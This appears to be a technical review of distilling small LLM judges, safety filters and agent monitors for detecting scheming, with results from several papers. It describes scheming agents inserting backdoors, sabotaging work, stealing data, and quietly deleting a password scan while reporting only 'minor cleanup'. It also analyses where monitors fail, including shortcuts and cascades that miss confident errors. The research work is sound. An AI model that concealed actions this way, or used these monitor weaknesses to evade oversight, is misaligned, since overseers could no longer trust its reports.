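Huang and colleagues conclude that training on a single task with a fixed prompt turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". On this view, the student learns whichever features predict the verdict in its training data, and makes little use of the wider knowledge that a 7B model has and DeBERTa lacks. Equal scores on a familiar test aren't enough to show this, because the test may not require that knowledge. On LLMBar, which provides better evidence, DeBERTa matched JudgeLM-7B on the part without traps and beat it on the other four parts, so the larger model's extra knowledge didn't help on unfamiliar cases either.

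Some of these losses matter less for a monitor than for a judge. A monitor does one job in one format, so it doesn't need to remember how to follow other instructions. But relying on superficial features would hurt a monitor as much as a judge.

### Whether newer judges do better

The four judges date from 2023, and later research largely confirms that such judges generalise poorly. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three newer student models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on GPT-4o's explanations of which of two answers to a problem was correct. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could tell which explanations reached the right verdict. Some students learned to imitate only those explanations, and others learned to prefer them to explanations that reached the wrong verdict.

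Singh and colleagues trained these judges on answers from older, weaker chatbots and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On the maths problems, every judge became less accurate. This might only be because stronger chatbots make subtler mistakes, so they trained a second set of judges on the stronger chatbots' answers and gave both sets the same test. The second set always did better. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for a 24B judge trained on both right and wrong explanations. The gain was minimal for judges trained only to imitate right explanations, which suggests that most of their drop came from harder answers rather than outdated training.

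Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and the 24B model had the largest drops. A monitor will have to handle both kinds of change, because developers keep releasing stronger agents and users keep giving them new tasks. A monitor updated for stronger agents may at least stay about as accurate on the old ones, since judges trained on the stronger chatbots' answers lost little or no accuracy on the weaker chatbots' answers.

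Two other papers are more encouraging about small judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a 3B model trained as a judge scored 0.245 on a measure of inconsistency, compared with 0.530 for its base model. This doesn't show better judgment, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is also perfectly consistent. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that specialised judges have no consistent advantage over general models, but that its own compact judge beat every 70B model in the comparison despite being about a fifth of their size. Its training included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the quality of its own outputs instead of having it copy a teacher's. Small models can therefore be good judges, but this result doesn't show that training them to copy verdicts is enough.

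### Shortcuts in agent transcripts

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a clear case in judges that read agents' transcripts to identify the step where a task went wrong.

One of their benchmarks contains 311 runs of an agent playing a text game. The benchmark's developers planted an error in each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the run continue. By accident, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error in all but one run, so picking the last step with reasoning would locate the error 99.7% of the time without reading any of the text.

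Xu and Gao trained models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on this benchmark's labels, training each model twice. Both models scored between 99.7% and 100% on runs they had not trained on, while GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. The researchers then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. The 1.5B model's score fell by 98 and 99 points in its two trained versions, and the 8B model's fell by 36 and 31. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points, and the 8B model without this training lost only 4.5.

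No teacher was involved, and the labels were correct. The shortcut came entirely from how the benchmark's developers made the data, so a perfect teacher would not have prevented it. An ordinary test would not have caught it either, because the test runs had the same flaw as the training runs.

When developers make harmful transcripts on purpose to get reliable labels, a monitor trained on them could learn to recognise signs that the harm was planted. In another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared planted errors with failures that agents had made on their own. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The difference may partly reflect the type of task, since every coding failure was planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work.

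Distillation can worsen a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) reports experiments on text and image classifiers of several sizes. One task tests whether a model can tell water birds from land birds when the background of the photograph, which usually indicates the right answer, is misleading. The students relied on such shortcuts more than their teachers did, and the difference was larger when the student was much smaller than the teacher. Larger teachers did not reliably produce more robust students.

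They also trained the same small models without a teacher. Distillation improved the students' results on familiar data but made almost no difference on out-of-distribution data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would therefore overestimate how much the teacher had helped.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies. Without them, students differed from their teachers by an average of 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 points on out-of-distribution data. Training both models on data designed to weaken the shortcuts reduced these differences to 2.3 and 5.4 points. Distilling in steps through models of intermediate size reduced them to 3.6 and 5.9, and starting the student from some of the teacher's weights reduced them to 4.7 and 6.5. Changing the data helped most, which fits Xu and Gao's finding that the shortcut can be in the data before any teacher is involved.

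### A safety filter tested on independent labels

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, wanted a safety filter that could run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Their teacher model was Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety filter with 8 billion parameters. It labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or as belonging to one of seven harmful categories, such as self-harm or hate speech. The student models were 16 to roughly 2,000 times smaller than the teacher. The study also included a baseline with no neural network, which weighted words and fragments of words.

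They scored every model on 6,361 prompts, using labels from the original benchmarks rather than from the teacher. Testing against the teacher's labels can measure how well a student imitates the teacher, but it can't reveal the teacher's mistakes, and it penalises any student that corrects them. For example, if a teacher is right about 80% of prompts, a student that copies it exactly scores 100% on the teacher's labels, while a student that is right about every prompt scores 80%.

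The independent labels have weaknesses too. Cruz Filho and colleagues mapped each benchmark's categories onto their own seven without checking the mapping against human judgment. They also chose the teacher by testing several filters on this same benchmark, which may slightly inflate the teacher's scores.

The table gives the main results. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The F1 scores are averages over the seven categories. The reference set and the adversarial set contain only harmful prompts. The false-alarm figures come from 600 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful.

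| Model | Parameters | F1, reference set | F1, adversarial set | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| Word-weighting baseline | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

The teacher outperforms the students on the reference set. On the adversarial set, the three neural students in the table roughly match it, and DistilBERT's lead is within the margin of error. The baseline beats every neural student on the reference set, so vocabulary alone is enough to sort many harmful prompts into the right categories. But the baseline also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, which a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown.

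The 500-million-parameter student had the lowest false-alarm rate, 3.8% (23 false alarms) against the teacher's 4.8% (29), though the confidence intervals overlap widely (2.3% to 5.3%, and 3.2% to 6.5%). It also blocked fewer harmful prompts, 70.8% against 73.6%. DistilBERT, the other student, blocked more, 77.1%, but raised over twice as many false alarms as the teacher. The three models would produce this pattern if they judged about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they raised an alarm. Cruz Filho and colleagues used the same threshold for all three, so we can't tell from these results whether either student would be better than the teacher at the same false-alarm rate.

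Models of every size did badly on harmful advice, a category that covers dangerous medical, legal or financial guidance and other harm done through advice. F1 was about 0.20 across the full benchmark, and the models found only about 14% of cases. Most of the time they labelled the prompt safe. Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that the category is badly defined, because a failure shared by an 8-billion-parameter model and one with 4 million parameters is unlikely to be due to size. They may be right, but the students' failure adds little independent evidence, because the students learned the category from the teacher's labels and would have failed in the same way if the teacher couldn't recognise it.

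About two-thirds of the training prompts were safe and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so Cruz Filho and colleagues gave rare categories extra weight in training. Without this weighting, one small network blocked 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%. A lower threshold might have recovered some of this loss, but they didn't test that. The imbalance is worse for monitors, because harmful actions are much rarer in real agent logs than harmful prompts were in this collection.

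A student can also beat this teacher on average. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) trained a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, using the same Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher, and tested both on four public benchmarks. The student's average F1 was 0.736 and the teacher's was 0.708. The student scored clearly higher on two benchmarks, one of which was the test portion of the dataset it had trained on, and lower on the other two. It had trained on that dataset's own labels as well as the teacher's, and the dataset's labels could correct the teacher's mistakes.

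The student had most of its lead over the teacher without the paper's main idea, which was to have another model write 100,000 additional harmful requests for the teacher to label. Its average F1 was already 0.727 without them. The extra requests did more to help the student rank harmful cases above harmless ones. They raised its score on a ranking measure that doesn't depend on a threshold from 0.796 to 0.836, compared with 0.772 for the teacher.

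Lee and colleagues also got better results from the teacher's hard labels than from soft targets, contrary to the usual expectation. DeBERTa did better than a slightly larger Qwen model that, like most chatbots, generates text. Small models built only to read text do well in several of these studies, but prompts are short. DeBERTa's failure on Auto-J's longer items suggests this advantage may not carry over to transcripts of thousands of tokens.

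### Passing cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a small model handles the easy cases and a larger one handles the rest. Huang and colleagues built one by measuring a small judge's confidence in each verdict, which is high when the judge puts most of its probability on a few possible words at each step of its output. To isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge, they subtracted the same measure for the model the judge was trained from. They then sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4.

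Over four tests, JudgeLM-7B alone averaged 69.7%, GPT-4 alone 78.9%, and the cascade 77.5%. The cascade therefore recovered about 85% of the difference between the two models for half of GPT-4's cost. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, the midpoint, so the confidence measure was better than chance at choosing which cases to send.

Half the cost is still a lot for a monitor. At the prices Ferrao and Kumar list, having Claude Opus 4.6 check half of one million transcripts would cost about $47,500, so a monitoring cascade has to send a much smaller share to the larger model.

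Anthropic researchers have built cascades that do. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, studied filters for requests about biological weapons. Their first stage dismisses everything that scores below a threshold, and a large classifier examines the rest. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, the cost depends almost entirely on how the system handles harmless requests:

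$$C = c_1 + f \cdot c_2$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running the two stages on one request, and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on.

The first stage that needed the least compute was a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations of the chatbot it protects. The chatbot already computes those activations, so a probe adds only about 0.1% to the chatbot's compute. Another option, a copy of the chatbot's last layer retrained as a classifier, adds about 4%. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real architecture confidential. If the second stage uses as much compute as the chatbot and the first stage sends it 5% of harmless requests, the two stages together add about 5% with the probe, 9% with the retrained layer, and 30% with a separate small model that uses 25% as much compute as the chatbot.

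Cunningham and colleagues found that either of the two low-compute options could cut the computation needed for filtering more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two stages tended to make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage cleared many harmless requests that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. They did not test the filters against people trying to evade them.

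Both designs can leave a distilled monitor's mistakes uncorrected. Huang and colleagues' cascade passes a case to the larger model only when the small judge is unsure, and Anthropic's does so only when the first stage raises an alarm. A student that has learned a shortcut, or has copied its teacher's habit of excusing some kind of harm, may be confidently wrong, and the case will never reach the larger model.

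A cascade also gives up one benefit of distillation, because the untrusted large model again judges live cases, including the most doubtful ones. People could review those cases instead, but if the first stage passes on 5% of harmless actions, they would have to read 50,000 for every million harmless actions.

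## Agent monitors trained to write a larger model's reasoning

Most of the judges and filters above read prompts and chatbot answers. In *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*, Sinha, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on agent transcripts to learn a larger model's rationale as well as its score. The monitors were meant to catch scheming, in which an agent pursues an aim its user did not authorise and hides this from its overseers.

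Sinha and colleagues gave their monitors only the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. They left out the agent's private reasoning because it isn't always honest, and some training methods can teach models to hide more.

### From labelled transcripts to training examples

The training data came from five collections, each half harmful and half benign.

| Collection | Transcripts | Kind of work |
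|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 1,350 | Business software tasks, invented by a model |
| Gloom | 772 | Operational tasks with simulated tools |
| CoT-Red-Handed | 2,340 | Coding, with a covert side effect in the harmful cases |
| BashArena | 2,790 | Linux administration with high privileges |
| BashBench | 1,436 | Shell and system administration |

All 8,688 transcripts were labeled, because the people who built the collections had decided in advance which agents would misbehave. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe how they built STRIDE and Gloom in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. For STRIDE, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each transcript in one response, including the tool results, and revised it after a second model rated its realism. For Gloom, one model played the agent and another simulated its tools. Filter models then checked that each harmful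 transcript carried out the planned attack. The filters were given the plan, so they could keep well-hidden attacks that a monitor without it might miss.

Sinha and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher. It read each transcript and a written specification of scheming, then wrote four candidate rationales, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. Low scores meant honest work or behaviour that was suspicious but probably innocent. A score of 5 or more meant harmful behaviour, and the highest scores were for sustained, sophisticated deception.

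Each rationale had four parts. In an invented transcript, a user asks an agent to speed up a software build that takes 30 minutes. The agent stores downloaded packages for reuse, which saves 12 minutes. It also deletes a step that scans the code for leaked passwords, which had taken 20 seconds, and tells the user that the build is faster after "caching and minor cleanup". The teacher might write:

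| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observations | "The agent cached packages, saving 12 minutes. It then deleted the password scan, saving 20 seconds. Its summary mentions only 'minor cleanup'." |
| If innocent | "The user wanted a faster build, and the scan took time. The agent may have thought the step too small to mention." |
| If misaligned | "Without the scan, leaked passwords would go unnoticed. The agent may have wanted that and described the deletion vaguely to hide it." |
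| Conclusion | "Saving 20 seconds is a poor reason to remove a security check, and the summary conceals the removal. Score: 7." |

If a candidate's score disagreed with the label, the teacher rewrote the candidate with guidance from the label. *STaR* (2022) introduced a similar step for questions with known answers. If the model failed a question, it was given the correct answer as a hint and wrote reasoning that led to it. The training example left out the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

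Justifying a verdict is easier than reaching one. If the build transcript were labeled "benign", a teacher that knew the label could easily write that the scan was probably redundant, though nothing in the transcript supports that. A student trained on enough of these rationales could learn to make up excuses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, provided some protection against this by grading every candidate from 0 to 10 on whether it cited real evidence, argued both sides, used the scale correctly and was consistent. Sinha and colleagues kept only the highest-graded candidate for each transcript, and only if its grade was above 7. This filter probably removed some bad excuses, but it may also have removed some of the hardest transcripts, for which even a teacher with a hint struggled to write a good rationale.

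The students then learned to write the surviving rationales and scores from the transcript and a short prompt. The prompt did not include the specification, so they had to learn its rules from the examples. After that, the Qwen students went through reinforcement learning, in which they wrote their own rationales and scores. The reward was higher when the score was close to the label and when harmful transcripts scored above benign ones.

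### Scores in unfamiliar settings

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitors on six out-of-distribution sets that they had not used to train the monitors or to choose between versions of them.

| Test set | Transcripts | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,500 | Obeying instructions planted in tool results |
| CUA-SHADE-Arena | 955 | Sabotage and data theft while operating a computer |
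| IaC | 1,443 | Weakening security in infrastructure code |
| MLE-Sabotage | 148 | Backdoors and sabotage in machine learning research |
| Rogue Eval | 1,499 | Tampering with the code that runs a language model |
| SHADE-Arena | 850 | Sabotage and data theft with office tools |

Storf and colleagues used four of the same settings (AgentDojo, IaC, Rogue Eval and SHADE-Arena) to test their own monitors. In one IaC example, the agent's assigned task is to add a storage bucket, and its secret side task is to insert a backdoor with administrator rights. The researchers automatically checked whether each side task had succeeded and dropped the failures, about 49% of the runs with a side task. This makes the labels reliable, but the tests don't measure how well a monitor catches an agent that tries to cause harm and fails.

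The main result is the unweighted average of pAUROC@20 over the six sets, so the 148 MLE-Sabotage transcripts count as much as the 1,500 AgentDojo transcripts. The costs are for 1,000 transcripts.

| Monitor | Average pAUROC@20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 0.684 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 0.831 | $2.78 |
| Kimi K2.6, trained | 0.841 | $10.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (teacher) | 0.802 | $45.25 |
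| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.942 | $94.79 |

The 27B student beat its teacher at about a sixteenth of the cost. It also beat several cheaper commercial models that Sinha and colleagues gave the specification but did not train, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.794) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.815). The 27B student was far behind the best commercial models, however, and the 4B student was far behind the teacher. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, is useful here mainly for comparison because few developers would consider it small.

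In every model family that Sinha and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger student did better. The score rose from 0.628 to 0.703 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, from 0.656 to 0.718 between the 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS, and from 0.578 to 0.780 between the 30B and 120B versions of Nemotron. Size was a poor predictor of the score across families. Qwen3.5-4B beat both GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-30B, although it was the only one of the three trained with reinforcement learning.

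To measure how the amount of training data affects scores, Sinha and colleagues trained students on six subsets, ranging from 204 to 8,688 transcripts, with nearly the same mix of sources. Scores generally rose with more data, quickly at first and then more slowly. The smaller model in a family usually gained more than the larger one.

They also started from STRIDE alone and added the other collections in turn. The biggest improvements came from CoT-Red-Handed and the two Bash collections, which differ most from STRIDE, but not every addition helped. Each addition also made the training set larger, so the experiment can't show whether the improvements came from more varied data or from more data.

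Storf and colleagues' results offer some support for variety. They used STRIDE and Gloom to improve a monitor's prompt, leaving the model unchanged. The improvement carried over to tests in working computer environments. However, a simple comparison of prompts did as well as heavy automated optimisation, and further optimisation led to overfitting. Synthetic transcripts may therefore stop improving a monitor fairly early, though tuning a prompt is much more limited than training a model.

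Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from imitation. They stopped reinforcement learning when the gains shrank and the first signs of overfitting appeared.

### How a student can beat its teacher

These students learned from the labels as well as the teacher's verdicts. Without the labels, they would have no obvious way to become better judges than the teacher. Suppose a teacher misjudges 20 of every 100 training transcripts. A student trained on the raw verdicts will probably learn any pattern in those errors. Sinha and colleagues' method corrects or discards those 20. On new transcripts, the teacher has no hints and keeps making the same kinds of mistake, while the student may have learned to avoid some of them.

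*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) provides theory and experiments for the general case of training on model-written answers. If a verifier, even an imperfect one, selects which answers to keep, the trained model can outperform the one that wrote them. Here the labels are a very good verifier of the verdicts but can't verify the reasons, so the method depends on Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for those.

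The hints also remove most of the advantage that stronger teachers had in Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments, since a weaker teacher with hints can supply about as many correct verdicts as a stronger one. A stronger teacher then helps mainly through better reasoning.

Developers rarely have such labels for real transcripts, and without them the teacher's mistakes would stay in the data. Even with the labels, the monitor could still learn the kind of shortcut that Xu and Gao found, because most harmful agents in both the training and test sets were following a secret task that someone had given them.

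### The same models without training

Ferrao and Kumar tested three of the same models without training them. They gave each model a full specification of harmful behaviour and asked for a single token, 1 for harmful or 0 for benign, with no rationale. The score was the probability the model assigned to 1.

| Model | Trained to write rationales | Untrained, yes-or-no probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
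| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.684 | 0.618 | +0.066 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.831 | 0.839 | −0.008 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.841 | 0.919 | −0.078 |

The untrained models also cost less to run, at $1.85 per 1,000 transcripts compared with $2.78 for the 27B student. The 27B student's lead over its teacher is not evidence that it learned better judgment from the labels, because the model could score 0.839 before training when given a suitable question. The teacher may also be a better judge than its score of 0.802 indicates, since that score came from written rationales.

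The trained and untrained models in the table also differed in what they wrote and which instructions they read, so the table does not measure the effect of training alone. To measure the effect of what a model writes, Ferrao and Kumar used a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, without training it.

| Output of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B | Average pAUROC@20 | Harmful cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
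|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no probability | 0.698 | 50.3% |
| Rationale, then yes-or-no probability | 0.692 | 48.7% |
| Rationale, then score from 0 to 10 | 0.666 | 31.4% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.486 | 23.9% |

This model did 0.032 worse when it wrote a rationale and a score, as Sinha and colleagues' monitors do, than when its plain probability was used. If the drop were the same for the other three models, their results in this format before training would be about 0.586, 0.807 and 0.887. Training would then have raised the 4B model's result by about 0.10 and the 27B's by about 0.02, and lowered Kimi K2.6's by about 0.05. The drop may vary between models, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that training helped the smallest model considerably and the 27B very little.

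For Kimi K2.6, training did no harm only if the output format lowered performance by at least 0.078. That seems unlikely, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote rationales and scores, and they reached 0.942 and 0.940.

### Why a written score can hide good judgment

The written score may do badly because it combines the monitor's confidence with the type of sabotage. In Ferrao and Kumar's version of the scale, open sabotage scores 5 or 6 and covert sabotage scores 7 or 8. If the agent in the build example had openly told the user that it had deleted the password scan, a monitor could have full confidence that the deletion was unauthorised and still give the transcript only a 5. It might also give a 5 to a transcript where it has only limited confidence that there is a hidden backdoor. A developer who ranks transcripts by score can't distinguish these cases, whereas a yes-or-no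 probability expresses only confidence.

Whole-number scores also produce ties, but ties explain little of the loss in pAUROC@20. When Ferrao and Kumar rounded the 9B model's probabilities to one decimal place, its average fell by only 0.014. Ties could matter more at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 3% of benign transcripts score 8, for example, the developer has to set the threshold at 9 and misses every harmful transcript that scored 8. Sinha and colleagues don't report how many harmful cases their monitors catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

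Writing a rationale can harm a monitor's performance even when a probability follows it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B safety filter and ran it with and without written reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1, including when the model was wrong. In one example from an untrained model, the probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning helped slightly when the model stated its confidence in words. This fits the 9B model's results, in which a rationale greatly improved the written score but did not improve the probability.

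A developer whose monitor already writes scores may be able to recover some of this loss without retraining. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B rate chatbot answers from 1 to 9, and compared using its most likely rating with using the average of all nine, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging raised accuracy from 69.6% to 72.7% when the model reasoned first, and from 72.2% to 79.3% when it did not. Averaging helped less after reasoning because reasoning had concentrated the probability on fewer ratings.

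### What training may have cost the larger models

The larger students may have become too much like their teacher. Before training, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.080 higher than Qwen3.5-27B. After training, the difference was 0.010, and both were within 0.04 of the teacher's 0.802. The labels removed the teacher's wrong verdicts, but the students still trained on its way of reasoning, which may have been worse than Kimi K2.6's own. This would be the reverse of the capacity gap, with a teacher too weak for the student. Qwen3.5-27B was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the two students' training differed slightly.

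Forgetting may also have played a part. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models forget more when training moves them further from their original behaviour on the new task. Imitation can move them arbitrarily far, while reinforcement learning tends to keep them closer. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes most of this difference to the data, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. Kimi K2.6 learned only from rationales that Gemini had written, without reinforcement learning. Both papers measured what models forget about earlier tasks, so they don't show that a monitor gets worse at monitoring. But judging kinds of harm that are missing from the training data may depend on the same general knowledge as those tasks.

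The students may also have learned to rely on evidence that was missing from the tests. Ferrao and Kumar found that the published training files include the agents' messages to the user, but those messages are blank in four of the six test sets. A student trained on cases like the build example would learn to compare the agent's summary with its actions, but would have no summary to check in those four sets. The training files also contain the agent's private reasoning in 1,340 of the 1,350 STRIDE transcripts, although Sinha and colleagues had meant to exclude it. A student could have learned to look for an admission of bad intent in that reasoning.

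Ferrao and Kumar aren't certain that Sinha and colleagues' experiments used these exact files. If the original test transcripts included the agents' messages, the trained monitors had more evidence than the untrained ones, which would make the untrained monitors' scores look worse by comparison.

The instructions also differed. The untrained models read a 945-token specification with every transcript, while the trained ones had only a short prompt. For the 27B model, training on rationales may have done little more than replace the specification. That would still save some computing power, but much less than writing a rationale uses, because Ferrao and Kumar's specification makes the input only about 9% longer than a short prompt would.

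The 4B model is the most relevant of the three for anyone who wants a small trusted monitor, and it is the only one that clearly improved. After training it scored 0.684, slightly below the 0.698 that the untrained 9B model scored with a yes-or-no probability, though the 9B costs more than twice as much to run. To find out how much of the 4B's gain is better judgment, a developer could run the trained and untrained versions on the same files with the same instructions, once with written scores and once with probabilities. The same test on Kimi K2.6 would show whether training damaged its judgment or only made that judgment harder to read from a score.

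## Agent monitors trained on a larger model's probability of harm

A monitor can also learn from a larger model without writing anything. Gleipnir is a pair of monitors that Ferrao and Kumar released in November 2026. Each learned only to predict the probability of harm that its teacher gave each transcript. The smaller monitor started as Qwen3.5-4B and the larger one as Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model than the 27B that Sinha and colleagues trained. Ferrao and Kumar used the same training transcripts and six out-of-distribution test sets as Sinha and colleagues.

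The teacher was Kimi K3, an open model. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 700 times as many as the smaller student has and about 100 times as many as the larger one. K3 uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. According to the card, K3 always reasons before it answers, but Ferrao and Kumar took its answer without any reasoning. The students therefore learned from judgments that may be worse than those K3 makes after reasoning.

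### One pass and one number

Like the untrained models described above, Gleipnir reads a transcript once, writes no rationale, and chooses between two tokens, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. A language model computes a raw score for every token that could come next, and the monitor uses only the raw scores of those two, $z_1$ and $z_0$:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

If the two are equal, $s$ is 0.5. If $z_1$ is higher by 1.39, $s$ is 0.8.

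K3 produced its own probability, $p$, in the same way. It read the 945-token specification with each transcript, while the students trained with a 133-token summary. The students therefore had to learn some distinctions in the specification from K3's probabilities, because the summary doesn't spell them out. For example, the specification distinguishes reading a secret, which a task can require, from sending it elsewhere.

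The students minimised the soft-target loss given earlier, $-p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$. If K3 gives a transcript a 0.8 probability of harm and a student gives it 0.5, the student's loss is $-0.8\log 0.5 - 0.2\log 0.5 = 0.69$. The table compares this with the loss for a hard label of 1.

| Student's score | Loss with the target 0.8 | Loss with a hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
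| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

With the soft target, the loss is lowest when the student's probability of harm matches the teacher's, and a student that is almost certain of harm has a higher loss than one that is undecided. Greater certainty in the label always lowers the loss when the target is hard.

Ferrao and Kumar used the known labels only to filter the training data. They dropped every transcript on which the verdict of the teacher, K3, (harmful if $p$ is at least 0.5) contradicted the label. This removed 852 of the 8,688 transcripts and left 7,836, so K3 had agreed with about 90% of the labels. Sinha and colleagues had kept such cases by having their teacher rewrite its wrong verdicts. The filter is simpler, but the students are never trained on the right answers to the cases that their teacher got wrong.

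It isn't clear how much the filter helped. Comparing single 4B runs, the filter raised the validation score from 0.846 to 0.896, but the average over the six test sets rose only from 0.776 to 0.788. That smaller gain could be chance, since three runs that differed only in the order of the training data ranged from 0.777 to 0.813 on the same test sets. Ferrao and Kumar also didn't run a control with 852 randomly chosen transcripts removed.

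Ferrao and Kumar left the original models unchanged and trained a small set of added weights on one rented GPU at $7.99 an hour. Each 4B run took about an hour and cost roughly $8, and the 27B run took 4.5 hours and cost roughly $36. The released 4B averages the weights of three runs, and the 27B comes from a single run.

### How close the students came to the teacher

Both students improved, and by far the larger gain was the 4B's.

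| Monitor | pAUROC@20 before training | pAUROC@20 after | Harmful cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.618 | 0.770 | 38.6% | 60.6% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.890 | 0.951 | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Kimi K3 (teacher) | 0.908 | – | 85.9% | – |

The 4B model started 0.290 below K3 and gained 0.152, closing 52% of the gap. At a 1% false-positive rate, it closed 47%.

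Some of the remaining distance comes from rounding the 4B's numbers more coarsely than usual, which Ferrao and Kumar do to make it faster. At ordinary precision, the averaged 4B scored 0.811, which closes two-thirds of the distance. Coarser rounding lowered this to 0.758, and further training raised it to 0.770. The 0.811 may be slightly too high, because Ferrao and Kumar decided to average the three runs after seeing how much their results varied on the test sets. Individually, the runs scored 0.792 on average, which closes 60% of the distance.

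Sinha and colleagues trained a monitor from the same base model to write rationales, and it reached 0.684. Gleipnir 4B scored 0.086 higher, but the two projects used different teachers, instructions and outputs, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. Gleipnir 4B is also cheaper, and its training needed no written reasoning, no second model to grade that reasoning and no reinforcement learning.

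A developer may not need all the transcripts. In an earlier experiment without the filter, Ferrao and Kumar trained a 9B model on subsets of different sizes. It scored 0.699 with 204 transcripts, about the same as the untrained model, then 0.811 with 996 and 0.823 with all 8,688. The scores did not rise steadily (2,004 transcripts gave 0.791), and each size was run only once. If the pattern holds, about $25 worth of K3's verdicts would be enough to get most of the gain.

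Before training, the 27B scored only 0.018 below its teacher, K3. Training raised it above K3 and level with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.942 and costs 229 times as much to run. The untrained 27B would be just as cheap if a developer ran it on the same system and read its probability in the same way, so the low cost doesn't come from training.

### The flight bookings behind the 27B's lead

The 27B student's lead over K3 comes entirely from SHADE-Arena, where the student scores 0.832 and K3 scores 0.574. On the other five test sets, the two models differ by at most 0.008.

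One task, booking flights for 16 conference visitors, accounts for 333 of the 850 SHADE-Arena transcripts. Attacking agents favor one airline that costs about twice as much as the alternatives, giving it a median of 97% of the tickets, compared with 9% in honest runs. Counting that airline's tickets would separate the two groups perfectly.

It is debatable whether the expensive bookings are harmful. The user had told the agent to book "whatever flights you think are best", and a file that appears in both attack and honest runs lists many of the visitors as members of that airline's loyalty programme. K3 ranks many of the attack runs below the most suspicious honest ones, which is defensible even though it counts as a mistake under the labels.

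Without this task, the 27B averages 0.972 and K3 averages 0.969. The student therefore matches its teacher on the other tests, but there is no good evidence that the student is better. The flight task score also seems fragile. When Ferrao and Kumar switched the 27B to coarser arithmetic, its average rose from 0.935 to 0.951, and the flight task accounts for that rise too. There is no obvious reason why coarser arithmetic would improve a model's judgment, so some of the lead is probably luck.

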